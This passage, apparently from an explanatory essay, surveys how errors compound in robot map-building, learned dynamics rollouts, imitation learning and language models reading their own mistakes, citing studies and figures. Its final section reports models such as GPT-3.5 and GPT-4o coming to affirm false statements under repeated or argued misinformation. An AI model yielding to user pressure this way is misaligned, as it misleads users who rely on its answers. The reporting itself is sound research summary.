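| 1 | 9.09 | 1 |
| 5 | 9.80 | 5 |
| 9 | 9.89 | 9 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 10 |

The penalty for keeping the false closures hardly rises as more are added, because even shrinking all ten steps to nothing would add a penalty of only 10. With ten false closures, keeping them gives a lower total penalty than switching them off, and the map collapses to about 10 centimetres. A single correct sighting of the start from the ten-metre mark would prevent this. To keep the false map, the optimiser would have to switch off that sighting too, which would raise the false map's penalty to 10.9, against 10 for the true one.

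Sünderhauf and Protzel's method did no better than an ordinary optimiser on one dataset, from a four-level parking garage. The dataset had 4,615 true closures, but only two strands of odometry along the driveways connected the levels, so the method had little evidence of where each level lay relative to the others. It failed to switch off a group of false closures between levels, and the levels ended up in the wrong places. Sünderhauf and Protzel suggest that the software may need other knowledge about the building, such as that floors are level and cannot intersect. Some runs on the other datasets also had groups of about twenty false closures that agreed with one another, but the parts of those maps were presumably connected well enough for the true constraints to outweigh the false ones.

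Lajoie and colleagues instead link the switches of closures that are likely to be wrong together, which lowers the penalty for dropping them as a group. As an extreme case, suppose the ten closures in the example shared a single penalty of 1. The total penalty for dropping them would then be 1 instead of 10, and the true map would easily score better than the false one. The method produced correct maps even when half of the closures were false and highly correlated, though the software was slow. The risk is that linking also lowers the penalty for dropping a group of true closures.

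Some methods, such as the pairwise consistency maximisation (PCM) used in *Geometric Multi-Session Map Merging with Learned Local Descriptors* (2025), keep the largest set of closures in which every pair is compatible. This works only if the largest such set is the true one. In *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026), Holden, Dayoub and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't by simulating five Moon rovers, one or two of which reported a false route and sightings of the other rovers that fitted it. GNC and PCM rejected only 4% to 7% of the false measurements, because discarding the true sightings that contradicted the false route took fewer rejections.

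Holden and colleagues had more success by judging each rover as a whole. Their method looks for a group of rovers whose sightings of one another fit their reported routes, while sightings between the group and the other rovers do not. It then discards everything the other rovers reported. This removed about 90% of the false measurements when sightings included distance and direction. With direction alone, it removed 83% when there was one false rover and 65% when there were two that cooperated. The method assumes that no more than half of the rovers are unreliable, and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

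### Going back to an accepted closure

A moving robot must decide quickly whether to accept each closure. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) begins with a fast test called IPC. It solves the part of the map that the new closure affects and accepts the closure only if every squared residual stays below a limit, commonly 3.84. With ordinary least squares, the false closure in the ten-step example would pass, since each squared residual is 0.83. IPC therefore gives odometry ten times its normal weight when solving. Each step then shrinks only to 0.5 metres, which leaves the closure with a residual of 5, and its square of 25 fails the test.

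A long drive without closures weakens this protection. If a closure were wrong by the same 10 metres after a hundred steps, its residual would be 0.91 even with the extra weight on odometry, and IPC would accept it. IPC never rechecks a closure it has accepted, so the false one would stay in the map and distort later tests.

TACO adds a second check. After every ten accepted closures, it gives each of the ten a switch, solves again and discards any closures that don't fit. If it discards one, it recalculates the map from the remaining measurements. Olivastri and colleagues compared the methods on four two-dimensional datasets with random false closures, counting a run as a success if the route's error was below 0.75 metres. The 90% column covers three of the datasets.

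| Method | Success with 10% false closures | With 50% | With 90% | Average time per new closure, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable constraints | 100% | 95% | 87% | 3.6 s |
| GNC | 100% | 92.5% | 63% | 23 s |
| IPC alone | 90% | 67.5% | not reported | 0.05 s |
| TACO | 100% | 90% | 53% | 0.05 s |

When half of the closures were false, rechecking raised the success rate from 67.5% to 90% and added almost no time. The Huber loss failed in every run, even with 10% false closures. TACO's own recheck doesn't return to a closure that has passed both stages, and it can't restore a true closure that IPC rejected by mistake.

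TACO can undo an error because it stores the odometry and the closures as separate measurements. In the ten-step example, removing the false closure and solving again restores the 10-metre map exactly. If the robot had saved only the finished 0.91-metre map, deleting the closure would not correct it, because the true step lengths would be gone, just as past readings are gone from the trolley's filter.

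The optimiser can restore the poses from stored measurements, but other software may already have used the wrong ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that a separate program sometimes builds the detailed map from the estimated poses. After the optimiser drops a false closure, that map stays wrong until the program rebuilds it from the stored scans and the corrected poses.

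## A learned dynamics model that predicts from its own predictions

The robot could repair its map because it had kept its original measurements. A rollout, in which a model predicts repeatedly from its own predictions, has no measurements after its first step. Unlike the hand-written models in the tracking filter and the Schiaparelli lander, a learned dynamics model is usually a neural network fitted to recorded data. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to plan.

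### Training on one step, predicting many

Each training example consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Training adjusts the network until its predicted next state is close to the recorded one.

The network was trained only on recorded states as inputs, but in a fifty-step rollout every input after the first is one of its own predictions. Each prediction is slightly wrong and may not resemble any recorded state, so a network that predicts single steps well can do badly by step thirty.

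A rollout carries forward any error in its starting state, such as a pole angle off by 0.01 radians, and the network adds a small error at every step.

### How large the error can become

Let s(t) be the true state, p(t) the predicted one, and e(t) the distance between them. Let f be the real system and g the learned model, with the same actions in both. After one more step, the difference between prediction and truth is

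p(t+1) − s(t+1) = [g(p(t)) − g(s(t))] + [g(s(t)) − f(s(t))].

The first bracket compares the model's predictions from two different states. If L is the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between any two states in one step, this bracket is at most L · e(t). Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant, and it acts as a worst-case growth factor. The second bracket is the model's error on a single step from a true state, which is at most some number ε. So

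e(t+1) ≤ L · e(t) + ε,

and applying this H times gives

e(H) ≤ Lᴴ · e(0) + ε · (1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = Lᴴ · e(0) + ε · (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the last term is simply ε · H. The table gives both parts of the bound after 50 steps.

| L | From a starting error of 0.01 | From a new error of up to 0.001 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 1.16 |

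With L = 1.1, the one false datum at the start can contribute as much error as all the later errors together. With L = 0.9, its effect almost vanishes, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the model itself.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound for models that predict probabilities. They also showed that L can be the sensitivity of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller. If the real system damps disturbances, the bound doesn't grow without limit even when the model is oversensitive. But ε must then hold in every state that the rollout might reach, including states far from the training data, where a network's error may be much larger than on the test set.

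### Why the bound is often far too pessimistic

The bound assumes that the system multiplies errors by the maximum factor, L, at every step. Suppose a system multiplies errors by 1.5 and by 0.5 on alternate steps. L is 1.5, so the bound allows a starting error of 0.01 to grow to over six million in 50 steps. The actual error shrinks by a quarter every two steps and ends below 0.00001.

Asadi and colleagues give an example of a robot on a grid with obstacles. If two robots start on neighbouring squares and only one square has a wall above it, a command to move up can double the distance between them, so L is 2. After ten steps, the bound would allow an error of one square to grow to 1,024 squares, which may be wider than the whole grid. Over open floor, the same command leaves the distance unchanged. If both robots move up the same column until they hit the same wall, they end on the same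 square and the error disappears.

The bound also ignores cancellation between new errors. Asadi and colleagues show that the error can equal the bound in deterministic linear models. For most other systems, a large bound means only that the error might be large.

### What drove the error in tests

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grew. They started with an artificial linear system whose stability they could set exactly, then simulated a cart with a pole, a robot arm and a four-rotor drone. They also used recordings from a real 27-gram drone and a real four-legged robot.

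The system's stability affected the error most. When the linear system was clearly stable, the error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the system approached instability, and once the system was unstable, it grew too fast to plot. Random noise raised the level of the error but didn't make it grow faster. Extra dimensions made the system less stable, but once Lambert and colleagues adjusted for this, expanding the state from 3 numbers to 81 had little effect. The network's size and depth didn't matter much either, and the best type of model varied by robot.

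The error can level off and still be large. On the linear system, the neural network did about as well over long horizons as a "model" that always predicted zero. Lambert and colleagues note that by the time the error levels off, the predictions are usually useless for control. Part of the error in this test was unavoidable because the effect of the actions changed at random between runs, so the network couldn't learn it. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold. The experiments measured total error, so they don't show how much of it came from the starting state.

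Song and Cai (2026) did inject errors separately in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, which modelled networks whose nodes might be software tools or tasks and whose edges might be dependencies between them. They simulated 50-node networks in seven layouts, from a simple chain to one that links every pair of nodes, and tested six kinds of model over up to 48 steps. When the edges stayed fixed, an error in a node's state quickly faded to the limits of numerical precision, while an error in the edges neither grew nor faded much.

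The danger is greater when the model also predicts the edges, because node errors and edge errors can then increase each other. Suppose each error alone would shrink to 0.8 of its size at every step, but each also adds 0.3 of its size to the other. If both start at 1, both are 1.1 after one step and keep growing by 10% a step. In 36 matched comparisons on networks with changing edges, models trained on such networks had about one-eleventh the error of models trained with fixed edges after 32 steps.

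Song and Cai also estimated a worst-case growth factor for each layout, multiplying a measure of its connections by a measure of the model's weights. The estimate averaged 225 for the fully linked network and 8.7 for the chain. Yet the fully linked network had the smallest median error after 32 steps, and that error was not growing. Song and Cai report that higher estimates tended to go with faster error growth across runs, but the estimates were a poor guide to how large the error became.

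### Planning seeks out the model's mistakes

When a planner picks the rollout with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all truly worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5. With 1,000 such plans, it will be about 3.2, so searching more plans increases the overestimate even though every plan is still worth 0.

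The harm is greater if one of the overrated plans is bad. Suppose the model correctly values 99 plans at 1, but values the last at 2 when it is really worth −10, perhaps because the model predicts that a robot can drive through a glass door. The average error is only 0.12, and a random choice would hit the door 1% of the time. But the planner is designed to choose the plan with the highest predicted value, so it chooses the door every time. Researchers call this model exploitation.

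A result called the simulation lemma limits how much value a wrong model can cost. It applies to a system that collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The most it can collect is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Let r be the largest error in the predicted reward, and m the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. For any fixed way of acting, the model's estimate of the total reward is wrong by at most

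r/(1 − γ) + γ · m/(1 − γ)².

The second term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. With γ = 0.99, r = 0 and m = 0.01, it equals 99, almost the whole range of possible values. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked how much of the two distributions still overlaps, and obtained the exact limit:

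1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − m)).

With the same numbers, this gives about 50. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this limit, which shows that it cannot be lower. In their case, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state with no reward. That one false belief halves the predicted value, from 100 to about 50. If a planner could instead choose an option truly worth 60, it would do so and get 40 less than it would by staying in the first state.

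Lobel and Parr show that planning in the wrong model loses at most twice this limit, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best plan and too high for the chosen one. In the example, twice the limit is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop the rollout early. With L = 1.1 and the errors in the first table, the total bound is about 2.3 after 50 steps but 0.02 after five. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the common practice of keeping rollouts under about ten steps to the squared term in the simulation lemma. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced a method that trains a system partly on short imagined rollouts, and found that even single-step rollouts helped a good deal. The drawback is that a five-step rollout predicts nothing beyond the fifth step.

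A fixed limit on rollout length also stops some rollouts while the model is still accurate and lets others continue after it no longer is. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore starts rollouts from recorded states and continues each one only while the model's estimated accuracy is high enough. An overestimate would let an inaccurate rollout continue.

An ensemble can provide such an estimate. The designer trains several models on the same task and treats disagreement as a warning. In the glass door example, if one model in five gives the plan a value of 2 and the others give it −10, the average is −7.6 and the planner avoids it. Training and running five models takes about five times the computation. An ensemble also misses errors that its members share. Schiaparelli's many simulated descents had the same weakness because they all relied on one parachute model. Lambert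 and colleagues found that ensembles reduced long-range error on some systems but not on others.

Another approach is to train the model to be less sensitive, which lowers L. Song and Cai did this by penalising large weights and training on rollouts of several steps. The resulting model had a lower median error after 48 steps than the similar design they started from, but an ordinary message-passing network did better still. A model with a low L also can't represent a system that is sensitive.

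Some planners don't need a rollout. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares simulating H steps and judging the result with training a model to predict each option's value directly. If each simulated step misplaces up to 1% of the probability, the predicted end state may be off by up to 50% after 50 steps, and the possible loss in the final choice includes twice that error. With direct prediction, the possible loss is twice the predictor's own error, which isn't multiplied by H. Direct prediction isn't guaranteed to be better, because the value of a long plan may be harder to predict in one go, and a predictor trained for one goal may not suit another.

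### Replanning from real observations

A planner can also keep its long rollouts but rely on them less. In model predictive control, it plans perhaps 20 or 30 steps ahead, takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again from there. It discards the rest of the rollout, along with any errors in it. This requires a new search at every step. It also fails if the first action can't be undone, as when Schiaparelli released its parachute, or if the observation provides no evidence about the false belief.

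Agents built on language models make rollouts in words. An agent may command a door to open, wrongly write that it is open, and plan its route through the next room with that sentence in its context. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, tried to catch such errors by pairing the language model with a small dynamics model trained on true outcomes. The tasks were workflows in which each item was pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. At each step, both models predicted which items would change. If their predictions overlapped too little, the language model had to reconsider its prediction or its action. The agent then acted and observed the real result.

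Most of the tests used a simulator that imitates GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the simulator, the paired system completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an agent that replanned without the check, and the share of wrongly predicted items fell from 20.5% to 7.9%. The small model that did the checking didn't have to be very accurate. One that predicted 84.3% of transitions correctly led to almost the same success rate as one that predicted 99.5%, so a checker may only need to make different mistakes from the system it checks.

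Results with the real GPT-4o-mini were more mixed. Across four sets of tasks, the check cut wrong predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more text. But every run that finished succeeded with or without the check, probably because a real observation followed each action and corrected the false prediction before it did harm. A separate measurement on one set of tasks showed a small gain, from 75.5% to 79.5%. On a harder task, following links through a large database of facts, 79.7% of predictions were still wrong with the check. Success rose only from 83.3% to 87.2%, and the runs used about 75% more text.

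### Learning to imitate an expert

A system can also learn to act by copying an expert, without predicting the results of its actions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest such method, a network learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. One wrong action can take the network to a state that no demonstration covered, where further wrong actions are more likely. Similarly, a student driver who has only watched a perfect driver has never seen how to get back from the edge of the road.

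Suppose the learner makes its first mistake with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps, and each step spent off course costs 1. If it never recovers, a mistake at the first step costs T, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore about

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5. If the learner recovers immediately, each mistake adds 1 to the total, so the expected total is εT, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected total for the learner that recovers and roughly quadruples it for the one that doesn't.

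Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that total error can grow in proportion to the square of the sequence's length. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), an example with only three states is enough to show this. DAgger, a later remedy, lets the learner act, then asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains and repeats, so the learner gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it outperformed earlier methods.

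With DAgger, the total penalty grows with T multiplied by the largest penalty that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. That largest penalty is small if the car has only drifted slightly, but it may be as large as T if the car has gone over a cliff, where no expert can help. The total then grows with T squared again. DAgger also needs an expert who can answer throughout training and a place where the learner can safely make mistakes.

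### When longer tasks carry no penalty

Foster and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than older theory suggested when trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises the learner for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the task's length. If every step carries its own reward, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

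Roughly, this works because each demonstration tests the learner's rule over the whole task. If a rule would depart from the expert's somewhere in 10% of runs, the chance that 50 complete demonstrations never reveal it is about 0.5%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly and that it uses one rule throughout instead of a separate one for each step. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries its own reward, the dependence on the square of the task's length can return. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the learner's shortfall.

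This reasoning depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly, as it can with moves in a board game. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a tiny error is always possible. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when disturbances die out both on their own and under the expert's control. The proof covers learners whose actions depend smoothly on the current state, with at most some fixed random noise added.

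The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would make the other system unstable. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending either no commands or random ones eventually gave smaller errors than any of the trained imitators, because the imitators' own corrections made their errors grow.

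This is a worst case, built for the proof. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow in this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this growth. One is action chunking, in which the learner commits to several actions, such as four or eight, and carries them out without looking at the state in between, instead of replanning at every step. This helps here because the system damps its own errors without corrections from the learner. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help, since they show how the expert recovers. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

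Chunking is not enough if the system itself may be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no method that learns only from the expert's recorded runs can avoid exponential error in every case. The learner therefore needs more varied demonstrations or a chance to practise and be corrected.

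## A language model that reads its own mistakes

A language model also learns by imitation, training to predict the next piece of text in documents that people wrote. When it writes, each piece it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so after a few paragraphs it is working largely from text that nobody has checked. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Like the student driver, the model may have had little practice recovering from its own mistakes.

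### How far a constant error rate would let it get

A common argument that such models must fail on long tasks rests on the formula for a perfect run, pᵗ for t steps with accuracy p. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, presented a version of it in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that the model predicts from its own output). Setting pᵗ equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the length of task at which success falls to s:

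H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, which gives the 69 steps mentioned earlier. The table rounds each horizon up to a whole step.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 224 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 2,232 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. So the formula can support optimism as well as LeCun's conclusion.

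The formula behind these figures assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that none are repaired. If a model errs in 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of its errors in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting harm, and the horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to 693. Experiments are needed to test whether real models meet either assumption.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote down only the new total. If "apple" stands for 40 and "river" for −12, the correct answers are 40 and then 28.

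The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

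A mistake can affect later answers in two ways here. Suppose the model writes 50 after "apple" instead of 40, then correctly subtracts 12 and writes 38. Every later total will be 10 too high even if the model never makes another mistake. This error has a growth factor of 1, like the error in the A330's longitude.

The other effect is self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often because its context contains its own earlier errors. These new errors can be any size, so the running total may be 10 too high on one turn and 37 too low a few turns later. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so carrying an earlier error forward unchanged did not lower the score.

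Self-conditioning cannot make the first mistake happen sooner, because the model has no earlier mistakes to read at that point. A horizon based on flawless runs therefore doesn't measure the effect of self-conditioning. Qwen3-32B's short horizon must have had other causes, such as the difficulty of the sums or the growing length of the context. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that can still succeed after one mistake but not after the many that may follow it.

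### A counter that stays ten too high

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) isolated the constant shift in a different task. He gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. It answered without writing out any reasoning first.

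With nothing else in the prompt, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on each of two computers. Serval considers this success trivial because the model only had to continue an obvious pattern. He then changed one of the model's own answers, around step 100, so that its counter was 10 too high. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model had kept counting from the false value instead of recounting.

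In a second set of runs, Serval planted the same error but began each later message with the last correct count. All 20 runs returned to the true value, usually on the next step. In the growth factor formula, the reminder raised k from 0 to nearly 1.

The counter also went wrong without a planted error when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. It failed in all 20 runs on both computers, and on one computer 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Relevant text could also disrupt the counter. On one computer, a list of the codes seen so far reduced mistakes in spotting repeats to about a quarter, but the counter still failed in every run. Developers often add retrieved documents or notes to a model's context, and this result suggests checking whether these additions disrupt a value the model has to carry forward.

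Serval's last experiment tested how often the model needed the correct count while irrelevant text kept arriving. Each row of the table covers 20 runs of 200 steps.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| The correct count, from the second step on | 0 | 0% |
| The correct count once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |

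A single reminder gave mixed results. In five of the 15 runs with one reminder, the counter never returned to the true value, and in another it returned only briefly. Four runs recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later failed again, and one had too few steps left to judge. Some of the relapses may have been new errors, since the disruption continued.

These results come from one fairly small, compressed model, and the reminders came from an experimenter who knew the true count. A deployed system would need its own reliable source of that count, such as an ordinary program that counts the records.

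### Histories with planted errors

A long context can make a model less accurate even if everything in it is true. To separate this effect from self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the running-sum task with artificial ones and controlled what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the length of the context the same.

Even with a completely correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Since the length hadn't changed, the errors caused the additional fall.

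Serval found a hint that length or a growing number of remembered items can increase errors even without earlier mistakes. When he counted only steps whose histories contained no mistakes of any kind, the error rate for spotting repeated codes on one computer rose from 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% afterwards. The later figure is based on only five errors, and some of the later repeats were harder to spot because the matching code had appeared much further back.

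Sinha and colleagues tested three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters: Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large version of Qwen3. All three were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of planted errors increased. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context. That ability lets a user teach a model a format with a few examples, but it also makes the model more likely to produce wrong sums after a history full of them.

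### Models that reason before answering

The results changed with thinking models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before answering. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with thinking versions of Qwen3, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers reward these models for right answers during training, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the style it began in. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn more independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers, and presumably added up the words from scratch.

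Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't stop its accuracy from falling as errors in the history increased, even when the planted answers came with matching reasoning. Telling models to check their previous total before each turn didn't help much either. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking used up their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

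Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer because its context contained fewer of its past mistakes. This suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but in many tasks it would delete information the model still needs. It also does not correct a constant error. If the latest total is 10 too high, the shorter history contains that total but no earlier one that would reveal the mistake.

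Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six words, while DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per word. These were leading models in 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

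A running sum leaves out most of what makes real work difficult. To get evidence from more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion whether a given step in such a task was correct.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence

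*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) offers one explanation of why a model's own output can mislead it. The paper analyses "auto-suggestive delusions", in which a model treats something it produced as evidence about the world. It opens with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food system what is on the menu, and the system answers cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu is tacos, and the system agrees. When the customer asks again, the system says cheeseburgers.

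For example, suppose a model learned from transcripts of restaurant conversations, where half of the restaurants sold only cheeseburgers and the other half sold only tacos. The human staff could see the menu and named the right dish 99% of the time. Anyone who reads a staff member's sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" in these transcripts should be 99% sure that it is true.

Now the model answers in the staff's place, but it can't see the menu. It gives cheeseburgers a 50% probability and happens to pick them as its first answer. Once that answer is in the context, it looks just like the sentences in the transcripts. If the model interprets it the same way, the probability it gives to cheeseburgers rises to 99%, although it has learned nothing new about the menu.

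The customer then says that it's tacos. Suppose customers are right 80% of the time. If the model counts its own sentence as well as the customer's, the odds in favour of cheeseburgers are

(0.99 / 0.01) · (0.2 / 0.8) = 24.75,

or about 96%. If it counts only the customer's sentence, they are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 20%. The correction should have made tacos the likely answer, but the model's own guess outweighs it. This would explain why the imagined system goes back to cheeseburgers after politely agreeing.

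Ortega and colleagues work out an even simpler case, with a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. A model learns from an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. When the model has to choose without that knowledge, it picks a box at random. Because the expert's box always held the prize, the model then predicts with certainty that its own box does too, although the correct probability is one half.

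Their remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which in the study of cause and effect means something an agent sets itself. The model chose the sentence without seeing the menu, so the sentence carries no information about the menu. The calculation therefore drops the factor 0.99 / 0.01 and keeps the customer's. A system can still learn from the effects of its actions, such as what it finds when it opens the box, but not from the fact that it chose those actions.

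The remedy requires knowing what causes what. If the kitchen cooked whatever the system announced, the announcement would be strong evidence about the menu and should not be ignored. The delusion also disappears if the menu is in the model's context, because the model then has the same information as the staff. Ortega and colleagues show that training can in principle teach a model to treat its own actions differently from outside observations.

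In the running-sum task, the dictionary is in the context and no fact about the world is hidden. But a model trained to continue human writing may also infer how reliable a text's writer is. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, describing self-conditioning as a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

Suppose 95% of texts come from careful writers, who get 1% of sums wrong, and 5% come from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. The chance of an error on the first sum is about 2.5%. After one wrong sum, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 5% to 61%, and the chance of another error rises to 19%. If the model writes what such a writer would probably write next, it will make errors at that higher rate.

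The effect can also fade. In this example, each correct sum lowers the odds that the writer is careless by about 30%, and ten correct sums in a row undo the effect of one mistake. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that language models calculate this way, but the numbers are consistent with what Sinha and colleagues saw when they varied the share of errors in the history.

### Wrong turns in conversation

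In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues described how a language model's hallucinations, false statements it presents as fact, can snowball. According to Serval's summary, Laban and colleagues reported in 2025 that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

In conversation, the false claim can also come from the user. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested this by arguing with models over several turns. Under sustained misleading persuasion, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test of knowledge. The study also tested whether models accept valid corrections, because a model that ignored every contradiction would resist misinformation but also reject users who are right. A tracking filter's gate involves the same trade-off.

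Repeating a falsehood without any argument can also lead a model to agree with it. Jordan Rodriguez, Zachary Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven models by repeating 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, up to 50 times in the same conversation. They published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 as *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure*. Financial Express reported that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but agreed with 18 after 50 repetitions.

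GPT-3.5 was by far the most vulnerable to repetition. It affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its responses, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and under 1% for GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Most of the models held up fairly well against argument, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% under repetition to 22.2% under argument. Part of that rise may be a measurement problem, because the model often answered with sarcasm that the researchers found hard to classify. Newer models have superseded all seven models tested, so these rates are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

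In 34 of 100 sequences, GPT-3.5 switched back and forth, for example by rejecting a statement, accepting it and then rejecting it again, which the researchers call reverberation. Serval's counter, by contrast, kept its false value for as long as he watched it. The counter had to build each number on the last one, whereas a chatbot can check each time whether a square has five sides. The chatbot's context also contains its earlier rejections, which may help it to reject the statement again.

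Repeating a statement makes some small models more likely to rate it as true, but not all. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a test in which models read a simulated social media feed and then rated 100 statements, some of which they had seen repeatedly, for truth, importance, sentiment and interest, producing 336,000 ratings. Gemma-3-4b-it rated repeated statements as more likely to be true, much as people tend to. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on all four qualities, which suggests a general preference for the familiar. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly higher for truth but lower on other qualities. For GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, repetition had no effect on truth ratings and led to mild scepticism.

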